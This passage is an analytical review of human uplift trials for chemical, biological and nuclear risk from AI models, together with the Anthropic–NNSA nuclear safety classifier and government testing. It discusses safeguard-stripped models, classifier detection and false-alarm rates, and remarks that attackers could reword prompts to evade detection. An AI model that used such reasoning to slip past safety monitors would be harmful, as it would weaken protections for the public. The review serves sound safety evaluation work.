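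AI made no measurable difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so participants could read the information instead of searching for it. They had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Any of these could hide uplift. The first would also matter in a real case, because a would-be attacker who has already found the right paper may gain less from AI than one who hasn't.

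Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication, in what they wrote, of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They report this as 89.6% having little difficulty, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The team's suggested questions for participants' written reflections asked about unhelpful answers but not specifically about refusals. Where participants mentioned no difficulty, the safeguards might have failed, or the participants' questions to the models might never have triggered them.

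The paper reports that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify the models' answers, but no whole number of people out of 57 or fewer gives that percentage. All the main percentages do correspond to whole numbers out of 77, so the team may have counted some people once for each benchmark. If so, the figures are not shares of people, and a few participants who took many benchmarks could strongly influence them.

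### Amazon's trial in four domains

Gupta and colleagues' study is much larger than the other planning trials. More than 2,000 people registered, and 527 took part across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Each played an attacker with a fixed target and budget. The study used an unreleased model that the team doesn't name.

The researchers divided participants in each domain into three groups. A crossover group spent six hours writing a plan with a search engine, then returned on a second day to spend four hours revising it with the model. A control group wrote a plan with a search engine and did not return. A model group wrote a plan with the model from the start. Comparing the model group's plans with all the plans written without the model measures how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch, and comparing the crossover group's two versions measures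 how much it helps them revise one.

At least two technical specialists and at least two operational specialists graded each plan blind. The operational specialists had backgrounds in terrorism research, intelligence, policing or the military. When the graders disagreed widely, the team brought in another grader.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover, control and model groups | 45, 47, 45 | 45, 45, 49 | 43, 42, 35 | 45, 44, 46 |
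| Share rated as expert-level instruction | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Chance of delivery, technical graders: from scratch, revised | 12%, 11% | 7%, 7% | 28%, 17% | 8%, 9% |
| Chance of delivery, operational graders: from scratch, revised | 17%, 28% | 21%, 29% | 21%, 28% | 14%, 14% |
| Material uplift declared | No | No | Yes | No |

The chances in the table are average ratings of plans that people wrote or revised with the model. For the nuclear domain, they refer to acquiring and moving nuclear material.

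The group sizes add up to 531, but Gupta and colleagues give the total as 527 and don't explain the difference, which is too small to change the result. The table in their paper also gives the number of model-assisted plans in each domain, and these numbers match the sizes of the crossover and model groups exactly. An error in those two group sizes would have to appear twice, so the extra four people may come from the control groups, from people who took part in two domains, or from an error in the total.

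Another apparent mismatch probably comes from double counting. The researchers count 46 technical and 32 operational specialists, which makes 78, but give a total of 67. They also mention that the radiological and nuclear technical specialists, 11 in each domain, were largely the same people. Counting those 11 once gives 67.

### Whether the radiological finding follows from the rule

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if at least one measure improves both when people write from scratch with the model and when they revise with it. Each improvement must be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal at least a tenth of the measure's scale, or ten percentage points for a probability.

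Their written results don't show that the radiological domain met this rule. They report significant gains on technical measures for plans written from scratch but name no measure that also improved with revision. A measure that passed both comparisons should appear in red on their colour-coded chart of results. The published averages leave room for doubt because technical graders gave the revised radiological plans a 17% chance of delivery, and this measure could pass the revision test only if the same people's first-day plans averaged 7% or less. In at least one domain, which the researchers don't name, the two comparisons produced significant changes in opposite directions.

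The revision comparison is also flawed, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. An improvement could come from the model, from four more hours of work, or from a fresh look at the plan. Inviting the control group back for a second day with a search engine would have separated the model's effect from the other two.

The rule can also miss real uplift. Technical graders gave the model-assisted biological plans a 7% average chance of delivery. The rule requires a rise of ten points, so these ratings could not have met it even if the graders had rated every unassisted plan at zero. A rise from 2% to 7% would more than triple the estimated chance of delivery and still count as no material uplift. The technical graders' ratings of the nuclear plans could not have met the rule either. The finding of no biological uplift therefore depends on other measures, such as the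 accuracy of individual steps and the operational graders' ratings.

The operational graders gave the biological plans an average 19.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while the technical graders gave them 2.6%. The researchers compared the lower average with a 4% threshold they had derived from past plots, so the biological plans fell below it. The operational graders' average would have put them far above it. The comparison also leaves out the plans that people wrote without the model, so it can't measure uplift with either average.

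Another criterion was so easy to meet that passing it meant very little. Gupta and colleagues counted a conversation as technical instruction if at least one of the model's replies contained a word from each of two lists, one including "steps" and the other "gram", so even a cake recipe could qualify. In every domain, at least 96% of the assisted plans met the criterion, compared with the required 70%.

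### What an outsider can still check

The radiological finding may be right, and Amazon acted on it by adding safeguards before release, but readers have to take important parts of it on trust. The researchers describe their criteria as prespecified without pointing to a dated public plan, whereas in their table of earlier studies they describe the Active Site laboratory trial as preregistered. They number the criterion for material uplift differently in different tables, which suggests they reorganised the list at some point. They call the study a randomised trial, but when explaining how they formed the groups, they mention only an attempt to balance people's experience with language models.

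The radiological model group was also the smallest in the study, with 35 people. Readers need to know how many people the researchers originally assigned to it, because its average would rise if weaker participants dropped out.

An outsider could also ask whether the blinding worked. Facilitators removed phrases that revealed the model's involvement, but the writing style may still have revealed it. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI wrote longer answers and used step-by-step lists much more often. Asking graders to guess which plans had involved the model would show whether they could tell.

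Much of the missing evidence would be harmless to publish. Amazon could release each plan's scores without the plan, which would let others recalculate every comparison. An auditor could confidentially confirm the model's identity and the date of the analysis plan. The paper describes the recruitment rules and the scoring, so outsiders could repeat the trial with a public model, though at considerable expense. None of these checks could establish whether a plan would have worked, because nobody carried out any of the plans.

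Gupta and colleagues' last claim is the hardest to check. They report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds when they retested it after adding the safeguards, but they give no scores for the second test and don't say how many people took part.

### What recent model reports disclose

Reflection AI's report on Beam describes its benchmarks in unusual detail. For each biological test, it gives the number of questions, the version date, the scoring rule, the results of 12 competing models and the limits of what the score can show. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means no material change compared with similar open-weight models.

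Reflection AI ran a small human trial to test whether Beam would help a novice plan an attack more than Kimi K3, another open-weight model, would. This is a sensible way to estimate how much one more release adds to the risk, but it can't measure how much more Beam helps than the internet alone.

In September 2026, a group called MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the review, Anthropic already treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so the assessment focuses on whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for this higher level since the one Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. It asked the company to develop new tests with outside groups, expand its evaluations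 with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments.

Results from an earlier model suggest why larger trials would help. In a virology trial, participants using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Either Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5, or differences of about one error are within the noise. Readers can't tell which from the averages alone, and if the difference is noise, the improvement with Mythos Preview is also less certain.

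### Few trials with experienced users

Despite the shift towards experts, evidence about them is limited. Gupta and colleagues identify experts as participants in only two of the ten earlier studies they compare: OpenAI's 2024 trial and a 2024 Anthropic trial, which had 30 experts and found no significant uplift. Both trials used models that are now obsolete.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded experienced people. They argue that someone who can already plan an attack would make the model look more dangerous than it is, and that safety frameworks are mostly about whether a model gives people abilities they lack. The first reason is weak for a trial with a control group, because existing skill would raise the scores of both groups. Experts who score close to the maximum without the model might even make it look less useful.

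The second reason describes the frameworks accurately, but the people the frameworks leave out may be the ones to worry about most. SecureBio expects the first person to misuse AI in this way to be someone who was already almost capable and needed only a little help. Trials of novices also can't test Righetti's assumption that AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up those who already have expertise. A trial could reduce that uncertainty, but it would need harder tasks than those given to novices, and it would probably have to measure time saved and errors avoided, since many experts would succeed with or without the model.

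## Trials in the laboratory

A laboratory trial measures a physical result, such as living cells or DNA with the right sequence, rather than a grader's opinion of a written plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their trial as the largest public one of this kind. Most of them work for Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories. They say earlier laboratory studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, were rare and either very small or short.

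The team recruited 153 novices around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The participants attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The others were a warm-up with pipettes and a final exercise in measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

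The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The 76 in the internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The team blocked AI tools on that group's devices and on the network. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in. Four people in the internet group later reported occasional use of AI for the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

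Hong and colleagues registered the trial's main outcome before participants started work. It was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, with dropouts counted as failures. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun, but before the analysts learned who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, at times the team had fixed in advance, so an outsider can confirm that nobody rigged the assignment. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them together, and the scientists who tested them didn't know which group each came from.

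Blinding mattered because the team changed some criteria. After the trial ended, it cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach the original. The team still didn't know who was in which group, so it couldn't have picked the new figure to favour one of them. Oddly, the change meant that more people in the AI group met the final criterion for this task (14) than reached the "milestone" meant to mark partial progress towards it (ten).

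The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Preregistration limits how far anyone can reshape a result, but it can't guarantee that the result will be published.

### What the novices achieved

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The table compares these results with the success rates the team had assumed, based on pilot simulations, when it decided how many people to recruit.

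| | Assumed: internet, AI | Observed: internet, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes | – | 78%, 82% |
| Growing cells | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% |
| Measuring RNA | – | 7%, 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% |

The planners expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but it made no measurable difference there. Participants' conversations with the models suggest this was because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

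The best evidence of uplift comes from the cell-growing task. The AI group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points lower to 28 points higher (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which none of these results would meet. Because missing a real effect is usually a worse mistake in a safety trial than reporting a false one, the confidence interval is more useful here than the significance test.

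The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17, probably because it counts only the three core tasks, which account for 17 of the 22 steps. Nobody can reach a later step without passing the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start can carry through to the end and make either count look more decisive than it is. A statistical model of how far each person got avoids this problem, and its estimate of the probability that AI helped people progress is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

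After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which lets the result for each task inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Three alternative versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates, but five hand-picked tasks are weak evidence about typical ones.

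Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks, as Active Site does to explain the low completion rate, underestimates how many participants finished all three. It predicts about one finisher in the internet group and one or two in the AI group, but there were five and four respectively. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but the same able people also seem to have succeeded at every task. A risk model that multiplies average success rates for the stages of an attack, without allowing for such differences in ability, will underestimate how often someone completes every stage.

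### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

Based on the confidence interval for the main result, the AI group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. This range is more informative than the p-value of 0.759, which is not the probability that AI makes no difference.

The trial was too small to narrow this down. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a rise from one success rate, p₁, to another, p₂:

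people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 432 people in each group. A slightly more careful calculation gives 435, but the trial had only about 77 per group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and would need about 340 people per group. Even with that test, they had at best a one in three chance of detecting a doubling from 5%.

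Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed 13 finishers for a significant result. If ten people had finished with AI, twice as many as without it, the result would still have been reported as "no significant difference".

The team had planned for 90% power by assuming that success would rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. A large difference in a fairly common outcome is much easier to detect than a small difference in a rare one. After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that they had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

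To show that a model gives no meaningful uplift, researchers would have to state in advance the largest effect they could tolerate and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If that limit were a doubling of the success rate, and the true rate were 6% in both groups, a trial would need about 400 people per group to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling. When a developer reports "no significant uplift" without the group sizes and the interval, outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the trial ruled out.

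The trial rules out a very large effect for these people, tasks and models. The interval for the main outcome runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had earlier calculated the risk of a lone-wolf epidemic by imagining a trial in which AI added ten points to novices' success. The real trial did not find an increase that large with mid-2025 models, although its tasks and participants differ from those he imagined.

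### What forecasters and benchmarks had suggested

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents predicted the main outcome before the results were in and, like the planners, expected a larger effect than the trial found.

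| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance could explain some of these forecasting errors. With groups this small, the true success rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14% for the internet group and between 2% and 13% for the AI group. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group falls within its range, but the forecast of 27% for the AI group is above its range. The virologists' forecasts were too high for both groups. They may have underestimated how hard their routine work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to be sure that virologists in general forecast worse.

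Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down, but their figures show that 26 lowered them, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

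The forecasters treated laboratory uplift as relevant to the danger but far from the whole of it. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised their median estimate of the risk to 0.7%. They therefore thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. For an actual repeat in 2026, their median forecast for the AI group was 7%, and half of the forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. That range is much too narrow for a trial of this kind to confirm, because one extra success in a group of 77 moves the rate by 1.3 points.

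Benchmark results had also suggested a large effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, and novices in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues were far more accurate with AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that the experts who write benchmark questions, using technical language, already supply much of the skill a novice lacks. A novice has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer.

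Participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show a hand movement that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

Another possible explanation is that the participants used AI badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. The evidence is weak, because struggling participants may have asked for more help, and the interval around the estimate was wide.

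### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory known for nuclear weapons research, reported a much smaller study in December 2025. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried over three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each could make two attempts.

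On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. The researchers then tested the samples and confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. One person in each group had therefore completed every step without making detectable protein. This is a reason for caution about any trial that measures progress through steps instead of the final product.

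With five people per group, the groups had to differ by at least four successes for the result to be statistically significant, even on a one-sided test. The staff also helped anyone who was stuck, so that every part of the task would be attempted. That probably narrowed the gap between the groups, and the researchers warn against treating the internet group's success rate as a true baseline.

The pilot was more useful as a rehearsal. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and found it distracting. It also kept giving instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although its long answers slowed people down. A written benchmark would probably miss the invented button, since the mistake is obvious only to someone standing in front of the machine.

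The pilot's researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most people manage anyway leaves no room for improvement. But tasks can also be too hard. In the Active Site trial, few people finished the core sequence without AI, but few finished it with AI either, so the main result was nearly uninformative. It would help to divide the work into segments and let people start each one even if they failed the one before, which the pilot's researchers also recommend.

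Their advice on group size is less convincing. They suggest an AI group of about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance would call for 100 people. But how often AI leads to success can't be inferred from an attacker's persistence. And if AI did enable success for one person in 100, a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of including nobody it enabled to succeed.

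### Results for superseded models

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. By then Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's final weeks, so the result reflects a mixture of models, most of which were out of date by publication.

Specialists who run such trials think their most distinctive problem is keeping the AI model that participants use the same as the one the researchers meant to test. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the interviews with 16 practitioners, which RAND had published in March as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. Paskov, Wei and colleagues sorted the practitioners' difficulties into nine groups and rated how specific each was to language models. Only the problem of keeping the model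 the same received the top rating. Others, such as recruiting suitable people and documenting methods, are familiar from medical trials.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was running, and two of the trial's authors also worked on the interview study. Its conclusions are therefore not fully independent of the trial. The interviewers approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 who agreed worked for an AI company. Paskov and colleagues suspect that confidentiality kept the others away. The study therefore includes almost no one who runs trials inside companies, where results are hardest to check.

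One remedy they report is for developers to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers. This makes a trial repeatable and its result easier to interpret, but the result would still be out of date.

One of the trial's organisers proposes a different remedy in a personal post published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Independent teams would run large trials about twice a year, covering several models at once, rather than trying to fit a trial into the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers would use the results to interpret the quick benchmarks they run on every release. If a trial found a problem, the developer would tighten the safeguards on the model already in use. He acknowledges that this works only for releases a company can reverse, and a company cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

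He estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between his figures for two well-known biology benchmarks. He considers skilled staff scarcer than money, and four people worked on the trial for more than a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 435 people in each group would cost nearly $11 million. He says most of the costs are fixed, however, so the real figure should be lower. That is a modest sum for the companies concerned, and they could share it.

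Some of the findings will also go out of date more slowly than the models. The trial measured how often novices with only the internet succeeded, a rate that specialists had guessed at and disagreed about. Later trials can use this rate for planning, but they will still need their own internet-only group, because online material changes and new volunteers may be more or less able than the earlier ones.

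### Safeguards, stand-in tasks and the choice of novices

Because refusals could hide uplift, Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. But a model can also refuse because of its training, and Parry and colleagues describe only some of the models as having had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Refusals were probably uncommon, since the tasks were harmless, but the results still don't exactly represent either a helpful-only model or what the public could use. Counting the refusals in the conversation records would show how much this mattered.

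The stand-in tasks could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. The team supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial can't show whether AI would help someone obtain them, or whether most people would fail at that point whatever help they had. The team also simplified the DNA task and used a virus that was easier to make than a common disease-causing one. Eight weeks was short, since the survey Righetti used implied that most successful novices would need at least six months. A short trial might exaggerate AI's effect on who eventually succeeds if AI mainly makes people faster, but it would miss most of the effect if AI mainly keeps people from giving up.

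The volunteers also differed from the general public. Most were undergraduates, about half of them studying biology-related subjects, and those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged 115, compared with 100 for the general population. Higher scorers were more likely to succeed at growing cells. A less able group might have gained more from AI or had more trouble spotting its mistakes.

This trial is also open to the objection that people with some training are the greater worry. Because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, trained people may have had uplift for a year or more by the time a trial detects it among beginners. The usual reply is that novices far outnumber specialists, so even a small gain among novices could matter. Both points can be true, which is a reason to test both groups.

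Trials with trained people could be smaller if each person did two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in skill that makes specialists hard to study in separate groups. Active Site names doctoral students as a possible next population. The METR post calls for pilots with experts to begin now, because experts will be harder to recruit than novices and their success will be harder to define. A novice's DNA can be checked against the published sequence, but a new design has no reference answer.

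## Government testing with classified information

Reference answers exist for nuclear weapons, but governments keep many of them secret. A company that asks its model about weapon design may have nobody on staff who knows whether the answer is right. A government specialist can judge the answer but may not be allowed to explain the judgment. The people best placed to check an estimate of nuclear uplift therefore work in government, which does not release most of their findings.

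Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, have tried to overcome the problem that AI models are proprietary and nuclear weapons data is classified. Together they built a safety classifier that screens conversations for signs of nuclear weapons work. The classifier does not measure uplift, but it is the part of their work for which Anthropic has published figures.

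### Who knew what

NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would give out dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

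Anthropic says that after about a year of testing, NNSA gave it a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA had written the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company. Anthropic then used the list to build the classifier.

Neither side could supply real conversations for testing the classifier, because NNSA had to protect classified facts and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the labels matched the expected ones. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*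 reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

| Step | What NNSA knew | What Anthropic knew | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Claude | The model's answers and the classified facts needed to judge them | Whatever findings the agency could share | That the tests took place |
| Listing warning signs | The reasons behind the list | The list | That the list exists |
| Testing the classifier | The results on artificial prompts | The prompts, the results and the classifier | Three percentages and a rough number of prompts |
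| Using it on real conversations | Presumably no user conversations | The conversations and the flags | A few examples without counts |

The agency contributed to the test mainly by judging the labels. A question can look innocent to an outsider but still touch on something sensitive, which only people with access to the classified information can reliably recognize.

But the test doesn't show how much Claude would help someone build a weapon. The preceding year of testing may have produced evidence on that, but neither side has published any. An outsider can infer that the agency thought the risk worth monitoring, but a cautious agency might monitor even a model that gives almost no help.

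### What 300 artificial prompts can show

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It did not give the number of harmless prompts, but readers can estimate it. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of all prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. The smallest test of more than 300 prompts that fits these percentages would have 12 misses among about 230 harmful prompts, and between 80 and 90 harmless prompts.

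Eighty-five harmless prompts are a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged a proportion *p* of harmless prompts, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 85 would be (1 − *p*)^85, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.5%. The test is therefore compatible with any false-alarm rate up to roughly that level. If the prompts had been evenly split, with 150 harmless ones, the limit would still have been 2%.

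A rate of 2% or 3.5% could be a serious problem because nearly all real conversations are harmless. Suppose Claude's users have 10 million conversations, of which one in 100,000 is dangerous (100 in total) and one in 1,000 is about a nuclear subject. Anthropic hasn't published either proportion.

| False-alarm rate | Conversations it applies to | False alarms | False alarms per dangerous conversation |
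|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, the limit with 150 harmless prompts | All 10 million | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 3.5%, the limit with 85 | All 10 million | 350,000 | 3,500 |
| 3.5%, the limit with 85 | The 10,000 about nuclear subjects | 350 | 3.5 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because the harmless test prompts concerned subjects that are easy to confuse with weapons, such as nuclear energy and medicine. The classifier would hardly ever flag a request for a recipe. But the thousandfold difference between the last two rows comes entirely from an assumption about users' conversations, and only Anthropic can check that assumption.

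The company could show that its classifier's false-alarm rate is low by publishing the share of real conversations that the classifier flags. Even if every flag were wrong, the false-alarm rate could hardly be higher than that share. Publishing the figure would reveal nothing about any user or weapon. To show a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 with test prompts alone, the company would need to run about 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

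People easily confuse the two kinds of error. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful, then corrected this to say that it had labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as harmless. Among the 10 million imagined conversations, the corrected rate would mean about five missed dangerous conversations, while the rate first reported would mean about 520,000 false alarms.

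Anthropic has described some results from real use but has not given counts. When nuclear weapons were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. A flag therefore leads to another check rather than directly to a penalty, so false alarms do less harm.

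Misses are much harder to count in real use. On the same assumptions, reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged conversations to find one miss. Planting test conversations is more practical, and Anthropic did something like this by accident. Some of its testers, unaware that the classifier was on, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent. NNSA could run a better test by sending prompts from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many the classifier flags.

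It isn't clear that the 94.8% detection rate came from prompts that were new to the classifier. The two sides refined the classifier after seeing test results, and Axios reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train and to test it. If some of the same prompts were used for both, the score is too high. Even if all the prompts were new, 12 misses among 230 would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 3% to 9%. Someone trying to avoid detection would also word their questions differently from the test prompts.

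### Whether Claude had any secrets to reveal

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the exercise may be pointless. In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a *WIRED* article (Gault, 2025), she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

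A classifier's high detection rate is not evidence that the model it protects is dangerous. The classifier could recognise every question about weapons even if the model could answer none of them.

A model doesn't need secret training data to produce secret information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on Princeton University's CITP Blog, discusses the US Atomic Energy Act, which can restrict information about nuclear weapons even when someone has derived it from public sources. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A model trained on the same kind of material might combine it in the same way.

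The example also weakens the case for large uplift. In 1976 Phillips, a student who described himself as below average, produced a paper design without AI, so such a design was already part of the baseline. Nobody built it, and a design is only one part of making a weapon. An uplift estimate should measure how much further Claude took NNSA's testers than public sources alone would have. The agency may know, and it could perhaps release a rough answer without the evidence behind it.

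### Forty evaluations and few results

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main American government tester of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

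By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that companies had not yet released. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the new partners' models will be tested in such settings. NIST has not said how many of those earlier evaluations took place in classified settings.

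Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave American and British government testers. They received several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and helpful-only versions for measuring capability. They also received descriptions of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and direct access to its classifiers' scores. The teams were in touch every day during critical periods.

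Government testers get far more access than any outside researcher, which helps them find flaws. That access also makes their tests less informative about ordinary attackers, who don't have the company's documents or a live view of its classifiers' scores. A flaw that government testers found in a week might take someone else a year to find, if they found it at all.

The public has learned little from these evaluations. CAISI has published results for the Chinese model DeepSeek, which it judged to underperform in accuracy, security and cost. It has also released a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment includes results from a benchmark of how well models can exploit a software weakness they have been told about, compares Kimi K3 with other models, and gives 95% confidence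 intervals.

Neither DeepSeek nor the developer of Kimi K3 is among the five companies with agreements, so publishing those results did not breach confidentiality. Because both models are open-weight, outsiders can also repeat the tests. But the Kimi K3 assessment weakens the argument that results for the partners' models must be withheld for safety. Nobody can learn to hack from a success rate with a confidence interval. If institutes can safely publish one for a model that anyone can download, they could usually publish one for a model that its developer controls, so commercial confidentiality is a more likely obstacle than safety.

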